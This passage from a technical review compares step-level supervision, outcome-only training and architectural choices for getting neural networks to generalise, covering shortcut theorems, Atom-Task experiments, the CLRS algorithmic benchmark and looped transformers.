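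Labels can also fail because training doesn't find the right reading, even when that reading minimises the loss. This is especially likely when a wrong reading already gives the right answers. Marconato and colleagues tried a harder version of the digit task with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each containing two even digits or two odd ones. When trained on answers alone, all three systems read almost no digits correctly. Adding digit labels to the loss raised the F1 score for reading digits (a measure from 0 to 100 that combines missed and false detections) from 0.2 to 21.5 in one system and left the other two below 1. Adding a penalty that pushes the network to use all digit values about equally often, alongside the labels, raised the scores to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6.

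On familiar data from real driving scenes, concept labels raised the F1 score for concepts such as red lights and obstacles from 39.4 to 60.5, but the score for the car's actions fell from 71.4 to 68.2, perhaps because the network had been getting some actions right for the wrong reasons. Even so, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a review of this research by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), concludes that reasoning shortcuts are hard to detect or prevent without concept labels. Accuracy on familiar data can't reveal them, and the cheaper remedies each work only under particular conditions.

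### How quickly step labels eliminate wrong rules

Step labels may reveal a wrong rule sooner, even when answers alone would eventually reveal it. Suppose a rule gives the right answer on 99% of training problems. A learner that checks only answers will need about 100 problems on average to find an error. If the same rule gets some intermediate value wrong on half of the problems, a learner that also checks the steps will need about two.

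*CoT Information* (2025) measures this advantage for two idealised learners. One picks at random among all rules that fit the answers seen so far, and the other among all rules that fit both the answers and the steps. In simulations with 500 trials at each sample size, the learner with steps needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples to reach the same error on final answers. The theory predicted a factor of about 600. Neural networks do not search a known list of candidate rules exhaustively, as these learners do, so savings in practice could be far smaller. The error is also measured on new problems of the same kind as the examples. Neither learner can rule out a wrong rule that reproduces both steps and answers on those problems, however many examples it sees.

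### The theorem that step checks exclude shortcuts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, turn the argument into theorems about language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for a correct answer or for each correct step. They split the content of a problem into a causal feature $C$, the logical structure that determines the answer, and a shortcut feature $S$, such as particular variable names or the length of a sentence. The reward $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their first theorem assumes that on the training data

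$$R \perp C \mid S,$$

which means that for anyone who already knows $S$, knowing $C$ does not help to predict the reward. It also assumes that $S$ takes far fewer examples to learn than $C$.

Under these assumptions, a model can get nearly the full reward with an internal representation $Z$ built from $S$ alone, and training tends towards that solution because $S$ is easier to learn. Such a representation satisfies $I(Z; C \mid S) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This means that $Z$ contains nothing about the logic of the problem beyond what the shortcut reveals. Chen and colleagues call this screening, because the shortcut hides the true cause from the training signal.

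Despite its name, the theorem proves only that a shortcut solution exists. The claim that networks prefer that solution rests on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may weaken when the cue is hard to learn or the correct rule is simple. The condition on the training data is also strict. Cases like the stars and moons meet it, because position always predicted the category, but it holds only approximately when the cue sometimes fails.

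A second theorem explains why more data of the same kind do not help. Let $\eta$ be the share of test problems on which the shortcut still agrees with the correct reasoning, and let $\delta$ be the smallest average loss on the others. A model that relies on the shortcut then has an out-of-distribution loss of at least $(1-\eta)\delta$, however many examples it was trained on. For example, if the shortcut works on 70% of new problems, the loss is at least $0.3\delta$.

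Their third theorem, on step checks, is that if the shortcut $S$ "cannot generate valid transitions" at every step, then no model that maximises the reward for steps relies on it. In the proof, a model that relies on $S$ can predict the answer, so it has a low loss under outcome supervision. But $S$ carries no information about the intermediate steps, so the steps that the model writes fail the checks and its loss under step supervision is high. A model that uses $C$ passes all the checks, so the shortcut model is no longer among the best solutions.

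The theorem assumes that a shortcut cannot produce valid steps, from which it follows that checking the steps excludes the shortcut. This conclusion is useful where the assumption holds, as with the word "train" and the passenger counts, but the proof does not show that the assumption holds in general. The two-layer network that Li and colleagues used is a simple counterexample, because one set of wrong weights reproduced every step label and every answer in the training data but failed on a new input. A language model may likewise learn a cue that predicts individual steps, or write acceptable steps that do not affect its answer.

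The checker can also rely on shortcuts, such as approving any step that looks fluent. Chen and colleagues reply that step checks still work as long as the checker and the model do not fail on the same steps, and they suggest combining several different checkers. Their reply is sensible but adds another assumption, which would be hard to verify if the checker and the model learned from similar text.

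Their experiment tests for shortcuts more directly than the theorems do. They took 472 competition maths problems and had a language model rewrite them under altered rules, for example with addition performed before multiplication. Applying the usual order of operations helps on the original problems but gives wrong answers on the altered ones. With outcome supervision, the language model Qwen2.5-7B solved 79.2% of the originals and 43.6% of the altered problems. With step supervision, it solved 81.1% of the originals and 73.4% of the altered problems. Step supervision also narrowed the gap in a smaller Qwen model, from 29.9 to 11.2 points, and in Llama-3-8B, from 24.4 to 11.0. Models with outcome supervision often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated using the old one.

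These large differences, on a test that breaks a specific link, fit the argument well. But the paper does not describe the training problems or specify whether the step checks covered altered rules. If they did, the models with step supervision had practised the skill that the test measures. The shortcut was also carried over from earlier training, and a step checker can easily catch it because it produces a visibly wrong calculation.

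### A bound built from single steps

Liang and colleagues' proofs address the other half of the argument, that a network can learn one rule from pooled steps and then recombine those steps. Their model has seen examples of single steps but no complete solution of the target task. For example, it might learn to translate English into French and French into German, and then have to translate English into German by way of French.

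The proof that the sum of the step losses bounds the loss on the final answer is based on the model's first mistake. Until then, everything the model has written is correct, so its context is the same as under teacher forcing. If it then picks a wrong token, it must have given the right one a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least $\log 2$. The average loss over a step of $k$ tokens is then at least $(\log 2)/k$. A model with a low average loss on a step can therefore make such mistakes only rarely. Adding the probabilities of a first mistake at each step gives the bound.

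For the model $\hat\psi$ that best fits the training steps, the full result has the form

$$R_{\text{final}}(\hat\psi) \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\left[\,\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i(\psi^\star) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}}\right) + 2\sum_{i=1}^{T} \text{disc}_i\right].$$

- $R_{\text{final}}$ is the expected loss on the final answer when the model works from its own earlier steps.
- $T$ is the number of steps in the target task, $n$ the number of training examples for each step, and $k$ the number of tokens per step.
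- $B$ is the largest loss that a single token can incur.
- $R_i(\psi^\star)$ is the expected loss on step $i$ of the best single rule $\psi^\star$ that this kind of model could learn.
- The term of order $\sqrt{T/n}$ is the estimation term, the price of learning from a limited sample. It also depends on the size of the model and on how certain the guarantee should be.
- $\text{disc}_i$ is the discrepancy at step $i$, which is zero when the training steps and the steps of the target task come from the same distribution.

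The square root comes from reusing one rule. If a model had to learn a separate rule for each step, each rule would have an estimation error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the total would be of order $T/\sqrt{n}$. A model that reuses one rule learns it from all $nT$ examples, so its average error per step is of order $1/\sqrt{nT}$, and $T$ such errors add up to $\sqrt{T/n}$. With 9 steps and 10,000 examples for each, that is 0.03 instead of 0.09. The square-root growth depends on having $n$ more examples for each additional step. If the total number of examples $N = nT$ stays fixed, the term becomes $T/\sqrt{N}$, which grows in proportion to the number of steps.

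Liang and colleagues also prove that both parts of this growth can occur and are not artefacts of the method. They construct one task in which the final loss rises with the sum of the step losses, and another in which the estimation error is of order $\sqrt{T/n}$.

The discrepancy term covers cases in which the steps themselves change. Let $Q_i$ be the distribution of step $i$ in training and $D_i$ its distribution in the target task. Then

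$$\text{disc}_i = \sup_{\psi} \left| R_{D_i}(\psi) - R_{Q_i}(\psi) \right|,$$

which is the largest difference between the two losses for any rule that the model could learn. This is where a shortcut at the level of single steps would appear. A rule that relies on a cue may have almost no loss on the training steps and a large loss once the cue fails, and $\text{disc}_i$ must be at least as large as that difference. The bound therefore does not show that step labels remove shortcuts. It shows that a model with accurate steps will get accurate answers if the steps stay familiar, and it leaves open whether they do.

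The bound also guarantees little unless the training set is very large. Suppose each step has 20 tokens and the loss treats any probability below 1% as 1%, so that $B \approx 4.6$. Since the final loss cannot exceed $B$, the bound is informative only when the bracket is below $(\log 2)/20 \approx 0.035$. For nine steps and 95% confidence ($T = 9$, $\delta = 0.05$), keeping just one part of the estimation term, $6B\sqrt{2T\log(4/\delta)/n}$, below that value requires about 50 million examples per step. The training sets for Atom-Task, the main experiment in the same paper, contained only about 5,000 to 8,000 steps in total. The theory therefore describes how errors should grow but cannot predict the accuracies that the researchers measured.

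### Atom-Task

Liang and colleagues tested recombination on Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five operations are reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling every letter, removing consecutive repeats, and moving the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-4B either to write out the result of each operation or to give only the final string, and tested it on 500 new problems at each length. All three training sets contained about 5,000 steps, and the figures are averages over three seeds.

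| Training problems | Model writes steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| One step | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three and five steps | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

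After training on three-step problems, the model that wrote its steps solved 79.3% of nine-step problems, while the outcome-supervised model solved 5.1%. Few comparisons of step and outcome supervision show a larger difference on problems three times as long as those in training.

The table also shows that knowing the individual steps is not enough. The theory describes a model trained only on single steps, but training on the same number of steps arranged in short chains gave much better results. One likely reason is that steps in a long problem differ slightly from steps in a short one. At each step the model writes down the remaining operations, and a model trained on single steps has never seen a list of several operations. Even after training on chains of three, accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate per step would imply. At a constant rate, a model that solves 99.3% of three-step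 problems should solve about 98% of nine-step problems.

The model could combine an operation with others even when it had practised that operation only in isolation. In a further experiment, the researchers removed one operation from all the multi-step training problems but kept it in the single-step ones. With written steps, accuracy on nine-step problems ranged from 66.7% to 87.1%, depending on the operation. For reversal, accuracy was 87.1% with written steps and 5.5% without them. Experiments on two-hop facts, where a model has to chain one remembered fact to another, test the same ability without written steps.

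The argument also requires each written step to contain everything the next one needs. Liang and colleagues tested this by leaving parts of the state, including the operations still to come, out of the written steps. Averaged over the five versions of the previous experiment, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems, but only from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems. The model can in principle still work out where it is, because the question lists all the operations, but this probably gets harder as the list gets longer. Results with the incomplete steps also varied a great deal between seeds, with a standard deviation of 20 points in the version that held back letter swapping. The average drop is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is uncertain.

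The researchers also fine-tuned models on maths problems and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Qwen2.5-3B solved 64.4% before this training, 79.2% after training with steps and 19.4% after training on answers alone. The drop to 19.4% probably has little to do with shortcuts, because the original model could already write out its working and training on bare answers taught it to stop. When the researchers chose training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer, accuracy after training with steps stayed between 78.6% and 79.5%. They did not repeat these tests with answer-only training, so the results do not show that the steps made the model robust.

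Liang and colleagues attribute the failure of models without steps on Atom-Task to "overfitting to spurious correlations". Their experiment cannot confirm this, because they did not plant a cue in the training data or break one in the test data. A shortcut by definition does well on problems like those in training, but the model trained on answers to three-step problems solved only 75.9% of new three-step problems. It seems not to have found any rule that fully worked, even at the familiar length. The model without steps also had to carry out all the operations before writing anything, so the result mixes the effect of step labels with that of extra computation. Researchers could test for shortcuts directly by training only on problems whose final string starts with the same letter as the input, then breaking that link in the test problems.

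## The view that architecture and more computation matter more than step labels

Extra computation may explain part of the gain on Atom-Task, and in Gokul and Meher's experiments the positional encoding mattered far more than step labels. Perhaps a network generalises well when its architecture makes the general rule easy to represent and lets it apply that rule as many times as a problem requires. If so, training on final answers may be enough, and step labels may even do harm by training the network to follow a procedure that doesn't suit it.

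### Graph networks on the CLRS benchmark

The oldest evidence for this view comes from the CLRS benchmark of Veličković and colleagues, which turns each of 30 algorithms into a task on a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In a sorting task, every list element becomes a node, and the answer is a pointer from each element to the one before it in sorted order. In breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, the answer is a pointer from each node to the node from which the search reached it.

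A graph neural network keeps a vector for every node. At each step, a module called the processor computes messages between nodes, combines those arriving at each node and updates that node's vector. The same processor runs at every step, so the network can run for longer on larger inputs. When a network trains with hints, its prediction of each hint usually goes back into the processor. The networks train on graphs of up to 16 nodes. The test graphs have 64 nodes, and the networks get no correct hints during the test. The usual score runs from 0 to 100. For pointers, it is the percentage predicted correctly.

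*Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) compared three common processors on all 30 algorithms. Hints lowered each processor's average score.

| Processor | Mean score with hints | Mean score without hints | Algorithms on which hints helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing between all nodes | 51.0 | 60.0 | 8 of 30 |
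| Pointer graph network | 52.3 | 57.0 | 10 of 30 |
| Graph attention network | 44.7 | 49.5 | 14 of 30 |

The comparison is imperfect for the pointer graph network, which builds some of its connections from the hints. Removing the hints therefore also changed which nodes could exchange messages. But the other two processors show the same pattern, and Mahdavi and colleagues did not use hints for the rest of their study.

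They also found that some failures on large graphs have little to do with the algorithm. The benchmark gives node $i$ of $n$ the position number $(i-1)/n$ as an input feature. A network that performed depth-first search well on 16-node graphs failed on 16-node pieces cut from 64-node graphs. The only change was in the spacing of the position numbers, which ran from 0 to 0.25 instead of from 0 to 1.

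### Training without hints

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova give a reason why hints might hurt. Textbook algorithms work one step at a time, while a graph network updates all its nodes at once. To sort the list 5, 2, 9, 4, each node can compare its value with all the others and point to the largest value below its own, so 5 points to 4, 9 points to 5 and 4 points to 2. This takes one round of messages for a list of any length. Insertion sort places one element at a time, and a network that has to predict its hints must do the same.

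Their measurements fit this account. They trained networks on insertion sort with and without hints, and measured how early the pointers reached their final values. The network trained without hints settled almost all its pointers in the first few steps, while the one trained with hints settled them gradually, roughly in the order of the algorithm. The pointers that the second network predicted as hints also often disagreed with those in its answer, so it may have learned the hints and the answer as two separate tasks. Similarly, a network could count passengers correctly but still base its answer on the word "train".

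Rodionov and Prokhorenkova then improved the hint-free network in two ways. A network with hints feeds its predicted hints back into the processor, which gives it an extra round of computation per step. They kept this loop but did not score what passed through it. They also removed the position numbers from tasks whose answer doesn't depend on them. With both changes, the hint-free network beat the standard hint-trained one on 14 of 18 tasks.

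The count of 14 slightly overstates the method's advantage. Without hints, the four sorting algorithms are the same task, so one result is counted four times. Counting only distinct tasks, the method was ahead on 11 of 15. The hint-trained network also kept its position numbers, which may have lowered its scores. The unmodified hint-free network is a fairer comparison, and it was ahead on 12 of the 18 tasks. Most of its leads were small, but it scored 68.5 to the hint-trained network's 32.1 on heapsort, and 93.2 to 74.6 on binary search.

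For some tasks, the loss also included an extra term. The lists 3, 1, 2 and 9, 4, 7 have the same relative order, so any sorting method based on comparisons treats them identically. The extra term trains the network to give matching elements of two such lists similar vectors at every step. Adding it raised the sorting score from 90.7 to 98.7. The term provides information about the algorithm without using step labels.

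More computation made no difference to sorting. The score stayed between 89.7 and 91.1 whether the number of steps grew in proportion to the list's length or to the square of that length. For a problem that the network can solve in parallel, how the nodes communicate seems to matter more than how long they communicate.

### Hints as a source of invariance

Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, reply that earlier work used hints badly. Each step of an algorithm depends on only a small part of the current state. Bubble sort starts on the list 2, 1, 3 by comparing 2 with 1 and swapping them, and it does the same on 2, 1, 5, 3. On 2, 5, 1, 3 it compares 2 with 5 and leaves them alone. Let $X_t^s$ be the part of the state that decides step $t$, $X_t^c$ the rest, and $Y_{t+1}$ the next hint. Then

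$$Y_{t+1} \perp X_t^c \mid X_t^s,$$

which means that once $X_t^s$ is known, the rest of the state reveals nothing more about the next hint.

The paper's method, Hint-ReLIC, uses this fact to make pairs of training inputs. For each input it builds a larger one on which the algorithm takes the same next step, for example by adding elements to the end of the list. It then replaces the usual loss on hints with one that compares vectors across the pair. Suppose $f(x, i)$ is the vector for "node 2 is the parent of node 4" in the original graph. The loss pulls it towards the matching vector $f(x', i)$ in the enlarged graph and away from the vectors $f(x', j)$ for every other possible parent. A further penalty keeps the resulting predictions the same under different enlargements. The enlarged graphs had at most one node more than the largest training graph, so the network was never trained on graphs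 near the test size.

The table shows the scores on 64-node inputs. All four methods use the same processor. The third column includes the extra loss term only for the algorithms Rodionov and Prokhorenkova applied it to, which were the sorts, the two spanning-tree algorithms (Kruskal and Prim), binary search and minimum.

| Task | Standard hints | No hints, standard | No hints, improved | Hint-ReLIC |
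|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation points | 88.9 | 82.0 | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| Bridges | 93.8 | 95.6 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| Depth-first search | 39.7 | 33.9 | 34.5 | – |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 76.8 |
| Topological sort | 87.3 | 84.3 | 94.6 | 96.6 |
| Bellman–Ford | 96.7 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Breadth-first search | 99.6 | 99.9 | >99.9 | 99.0 |
| Shortest paths without cycles | 88.1 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
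| Dijkstra | 93.4 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 46.5 | 40.8 | 42.2 | 72.2 |
| Kruskal | 91.2 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Prim | 87.6 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 77.3 | 98.7 | 92.7 |
| Bubble sort | 79.9 | 81.3 | 98.7 | 92.9 |
| Quicksort | 70.5 | 71.6 | 98.7 | 93.3 |
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 68.5 | 98.7 | 95.2 |
| Binary search | 74.6 | 93.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 |
| Minimum | 97.8 | 99.2 | >99.9 | 99.4 |

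Bevilacqua and colleagues report gains of up to threefold. The largest is on heapsort, where the score rose from 32.1 with standard hints to 95.2. But standard hints had greatly lowered the heapsort score, and the gain over a network trained without hints is about 1.4-fold. Part of the improvement on sorting also came from a simple change to the hints. Adding the reverse of every pointer to the standard hints raised the score on insertion sort from 75.3 to 87.2 and on heapsort from 32.1 to 49.1.

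The average scores over the 17 tasks with a score in every column are 78.9 with standard hints, 83.2 without hints, 91.0 for the improved hint-free network and 93.0 for Hint-ReLIC. Standard hints were therefore worse than no hints, but Hint-ReLIC, the best method that uses hints, did slightly better than the best hint-free network. Its lead over that network comes entirely from two tasks. Hint-ReLIC is 30 points ahead on Floyd–Warshall, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, and 10 points ahead on strongly connected components. Neither task has an obvious parallel solution like the one for sorting, so hints may help most on tasks whose steps must be done in sequence.

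### Hints combined with a stricter architecture

Some later networks that used hints got every test answer right. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) trained a network on graphs of up to 16 nodes and tested it on graphs of up to 1,600. It scored perfectly on six graph problems, including breadth-first search and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. They trained it with hints that gave the algorithm's state after every step, but they also restricted what it could compute.

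One restriction is that each node selects a single neighbour to receive information from. Ordinary attention takes a weighted average, which changes with the size of the graph. If the right neighbour gets 20 times the weight of any other, it makes up 57% of the average among 16 neighbours but only about 1% among 1,600. The network must also put every node and edge into one of a fixed set of states after each step, so small errors can't build up. It can compare, move, add or increment numbers such as edge weights, but it keeps them separate from its vectors. Because there are so few possible states, the researchers could prove that the learned procedure is correct on graphs of any size.

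*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) applies a similar design to sorting. After training on lists of 16 elements, the network executed insertion sort perfectly on lists of 64 and 128. This required very specific step labels, including direct supervision of an extra node that carries a signal to all the others. The paper also finds that the standard hint-trained network had barely learned its hints. That network's vectors often contained the sorted list well before insertion sort would have finished. Hint-trained networks may therefore score low partly because they fail to learn the hints, in which case their scores are weak evidence of how well a network that followed the hints would do.

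But learning every hint is not enough either. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained a recurrent graph network on breadth-first search, using the set of nodes reached so far as the hint. They tested it on chains of 32 and 64 tightly connected groups of nodes, which are denser and deeper than the training graphs. Of 23 networks that differed only in their random seed, 17 were perfect on these chains. The other six followed the search exactly at first, then marked nodes as reached before the search reached them. All six had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. In 99% of those graphs the search takes at most five steps, so the hints hardly constrained the networks' behaviour after that.

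The cause was an input that the algorithm doesn't need, the number of neighbours of each node. Unusually high values pushed the network's hidden state away from the values it took during training. When the researchers removed this input and changed nothing else, all 23 networks were perfect on the deep chains. On random graphs with 800 nodes, the share of correct pointers rose from 58% to 100%. When they then let each node add up its neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, only 8 of 23 networks passed the test on deep chains. The step labels were the same in every case, so this is unusually clear evidence that details of the architecture can decide whether a network generalises. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training data also removed the failures. But all the networks had step labels, so the study can't show whether networks trained only on answers would have done as well.

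Work on the benchmark in 2026 has continued to focus on architecture and extra losses. *FloydNet* (2026) changes how the network combines information about pairs of nodes and tests the network on inputs of up to 256 nodes. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) adds a loss that makes the encoder, the part that turns inputs into vectors, retain the algorithm's current state. Neither line of work has shown that step labels are unnecessary, and the networks with perfect scores were trained with step labels and had strict limits on what they could compute.

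### How repetition can rule out wrong answers

A graph network applies one module repeatedly. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, argue that such repetition can itself improve generalisation, even when training scores only the final answer. They call any repeated use of the same computation self-iteration, such as the loops of a looped transformer or the tokens in a chain of thought. They think it helps because a function made by repeating one step many times must have a particular structure, which many wrong rules lack.

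Their simplest example is a rule that moves each of $n$ points one place round a circle. With three points, it sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 back to 0. The training data contain the first two moves, and the test is where 2 goes. A learner that can pick any function could send 2 to 0, 1 or 2 and still fit the training data perfectly.

Now suppose that the learner picks a function $f$ and must apply it twice, so that $f(f(0)) = 1$ and $f(f(1)) = 2$. It cannot choose $f(0) = 0$, because $f(f(0))$ would then be 0. If $f(0) = 1$, the first condition requires $f(1) = 1$, which violates the second. So $f(0) = 2$, and the first condition requires $f(2) = 1$. The second condition then holds only if $f(1) = 0$. Therefore $f(f(2)) = f(1) = 0$, which is the correct answer for an input that was not in the training data.

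More applications do not always help. With three points, the results are as follows.

| Applications of $f$ | Overall rules that fit the training data | Answer for the held-out point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Right for one of the three |
| 2 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | Wrong |
| 4 | 1 | Right |
| 5 | 2 | Right for one of the two |
| 6 | None | – |

At three applications, the only perfect fit sends the held-out point to 1. More generally, Xue and colleagues prove that if $k$ is at least $n-1$, the true rule is the only perfect fit whenever $k$ shares no factor with $n$ but does share one with $n-1$. For three points, only a third of all values of $k$ meet this condition. For 2,311 points, at least three quarters do, and for suitable larger circles the share gets arbitrarily close to 100%. Repetition can therefore make an unconstrained learner generalise perfectly, but real networks may not benefit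 in this way, because the effect depends on exact arithmetic that they need not follow.

A second example behaves more smoothly. A small linear transformer sees pairs of inputs and outputs from a linear equation and has to infer the coefficients. In training, the inputs have one of two variances, and in the test they have a different one. For an even number of iterations $k$, the model always fits the training data perfectly, while its OOD loss per coefficient is

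$$\left(\frac{(a-\gamma)^k - b^k}{a^k - b^k}\right)^2.$$

Here $a$ is the average of the two training variances, $b$ is half the difference between them, and $\gamma$ is the test variance. With training variances of 1 and 3 and a test variance of 2, the loss is 0.11 after two iterations, 0.0044 after four and 0.00025 after six. As $k$ grows, the solution that fits the training data gets closer to gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps and works at any of these variances.

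Shortcuts can also remain available however often the model iterates. In a third example, the true rule doubles an input. The model can multiply by at most 1.1 per iteration, but it also has a lookup table that can store the answer for every training input and gives zero on new ones. With one iteration, the model can multiply by only 1.1, so the OOD loss is at least $(2 - 1.1)^2 = 0.81$. Eight iterations allow a factor of up to $1.1^8 \approx 2.14$, enough to double the input, and the OOD loss is then at most 0.056. The training loss is below 0.006 in both cases because the table can make up the difference on training inputs. The result depends on a penalty that discourages use of the table. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut could cancel the benefit if it remained available after more iterations and avoided the penalty.

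### Experiments with more loops and longer solutions

Xue and colleagues trained a single transformer block, applied between 1 and 48 times, to make a series of jumps through a sequence of 12 letters. Starting from the last letter, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the same letter and moves to the position just after it. In the sequence A, B, C, A, the first jump goes from the last A to B, which follows the first A. After four jumps, the model must name the letter it has reached. They trained it only on sequences in which the positions visited add up to an even number, and used those with an odd total as out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

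Accuracy on familiar sequences was close to 100% with about 2 loops. Accuracy on the odd sequences, averaged over eight seeds, kept rising up to about 44 loops. A version of the model that also received the current loop number improved up to about 36. Four jumps don't obviously need 44 loops, so the extra loops probably help for some reason other than providing enough computation to follow the trail, as the theory would suggest. The test changes which combinations of positions occur but keeps the length the same, so it doesn't directly measure performance on longer problems.

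Mahdavi and colleagues had seen a related pattern on CLRS, caused by longer training rather than more loops. On the task of finding bridges (edges whose removal splits a graph), accuracy on large graphs rose from about 30% to over 90% after accuracy on small graphs was already nearly perfect. In both cases, stopping when the familiar data looked solved would have missed most of the improvement.

The second experiment used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on questions about the roots of polynomials, rewarding only correct final answers. The researchers varied the token budget, the maximum length of a solution during training. The OOD test used calculations with mixed arithmetic operations. Accuracy on polynomials peaked at a budget of 256 tokens and fell slightly after that, while accuracy on arithmetic rose steadily up to the largest budget, 4,096.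 Both patterns held when all models could write up to 4,096 tokens in the test, so they were due to the budget during training.

With budgets of 128 and 256 tokens, the reward stayed near zero for a long time and began to rise just as the solutions suddenly became shorter. The models had learned to answer with little working. Asked about $5x^3 + 13x^2 + 4x - 4 = 0$, whose roots are −2, −1 and 2/5, the model with 256 tokens listed the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2, called −2 the smallest and gave the correct final answer. The model with 4,096 tokens tested candidates, divided the polynomial and found all three roots, although it had wrongly rejected −1 along the way.

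These results support the claim that more computation can reduce shortcuts without step labels. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also finds that outcome rewards can be enough for longer chains, given suitable training data. However, the evidence from the language model is limited to three seeds, one small model and validation sets of 100 problems. Neither experiment included a model trained on steps, so neither can show that computation matters more than labels.

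### How far looped transformers extrapolate

Looped transformers trained only on answers can solve longer problems than those in their training data, up to a limit. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined the internals of two kinds to find out why. In their main task, the model starts from a given entity and follows a list of relations in order, as in finding the employer of someone's mother. The training problems had up to 11 relations.

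One kind of model received the input again at every loop and ran for as many loops as the input had tokens. It kept the current entity at one fixed position and moved along the list of relations, one per loop. On inputs of 15 tokens, the researchers could always read the correct intermediate entity from that position, although the model had never trained on more than 12. On inputs of 30 tokens, however, the model found the right next entity only 5.5% of the time on average from the 12th to the 19th relation. When the researchers replaced the vector at the fixed position with one from a run on only the first 20 tokens, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The replacement left the list of relations unchanged, so the model could still apply them, but the stored entity had become unusable.

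The other kind read the input once, trained with a varying number of loops, and stored each intermediate entity at a different position. After some extra loops, the researchers could still identify an early entity from its vector 96.9% of the time, but the model could no longer use that information, and its probability for the correct next entity had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single fixed vector raised that probability to 0.698. Neither model recovered well from its own mistakes, so errors accumulated.

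Some correct answers on long inputs also came from a procedure other than the intended one. In another task, the model starts with a number $s$ and repeatedly replaces it with $sx + 1$, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number $M$. When $M = 50$ and $x = 10$, starting from 3 or from 8 gives the same result, 31. A model can therefore discard part of the earlier value and still answer correctly. It can't do this when $M$ is prime and $x$ is not a multiple of $M$. The model with the fixed position generalised to longer inputs for all five composite values of $M$ that Liang, Jin and Pan tested, but only for one of the three primes. At $M = 50$, its early intermediate values were hard to find in its vectors, although its final answers were correct.

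Such a simplification follows from the arithmetic and works at every length, so it isn't a shortcut. Training on every intermediate value would force the model to keep information it doesn't need, much as hints force a graph network to sort one element at a time. On the primes, where every intermediate value matters, the models mostly failed to generalise. Step labels would have the best chance of helping there, but the study did not try them.

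### When a stronger cue makes robust solutions more likely

Outcome supervision can also overcome a shortcut that fits most of the training data. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. They chose the training examples so that the largest number and the sum were both odd or both even in 50%, 70% or 90% of them. In the test, this cue was always wrong. In 3, 8, 14, 5, 7, for example, the largest number is even but the sum, 37, is odd. The table shows the share of 30 training runs that reached 100% on this test.

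| Training examples in which the cue is right | 1 layer, 1 head | 1 layer, 2 heads | 2 layers, 1 head | 2 layers, 2 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 3% | 53% | 77% |

A head is a part of a layer that selects which tokens to draw information from. The stronger cue kept the one-layer networks from finding the true rule but made the two-layer networks more likely to find it.

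Chou and Hoang attribute this to what they call shortcut saturation. A network that has learned the cue gets nine tenths of the training examples right with almost no loss, so these examples barely change its weights. Most of the further learning then comes from the remaining tenth, the exceptions to the cue. At the end of training in the largest networks, the exceptions produced a gradient, the signal that changes the weights, about 17 times as large as that of all the other examples. In the one-layer networks it was about 9 to 11 times as large, but they still relied on the shortcut, so a stronger gradient from the exceptions is not enough on its own. A second layer may give the network room to build the true rule while it still relies on the cue. In line with this, the largest networks that succeeded gave the largest number 22% of their attention at the end of training, compared with 62%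 in those that failed.

The result has limits. A cue that is right half the time carries no information, so a network that fails under that condition has failed to find the rule at all, rather than fallen for a shortcut. Judging whether a sum is odd or even is hard to learn from answers alone, and a partly reliable cue may simply help training get started. With numbers only up to 10, the largest networks succeeded in all ten runs even when the cue was right 50% of the time. The benefit of a second layer also disappeared in one variant, where the label was the remainder after division by 3 and the cue was again the largest number. In that variant, a one-layer network succeeded in half its runs, while the best two-layer network succeeded in 27%.

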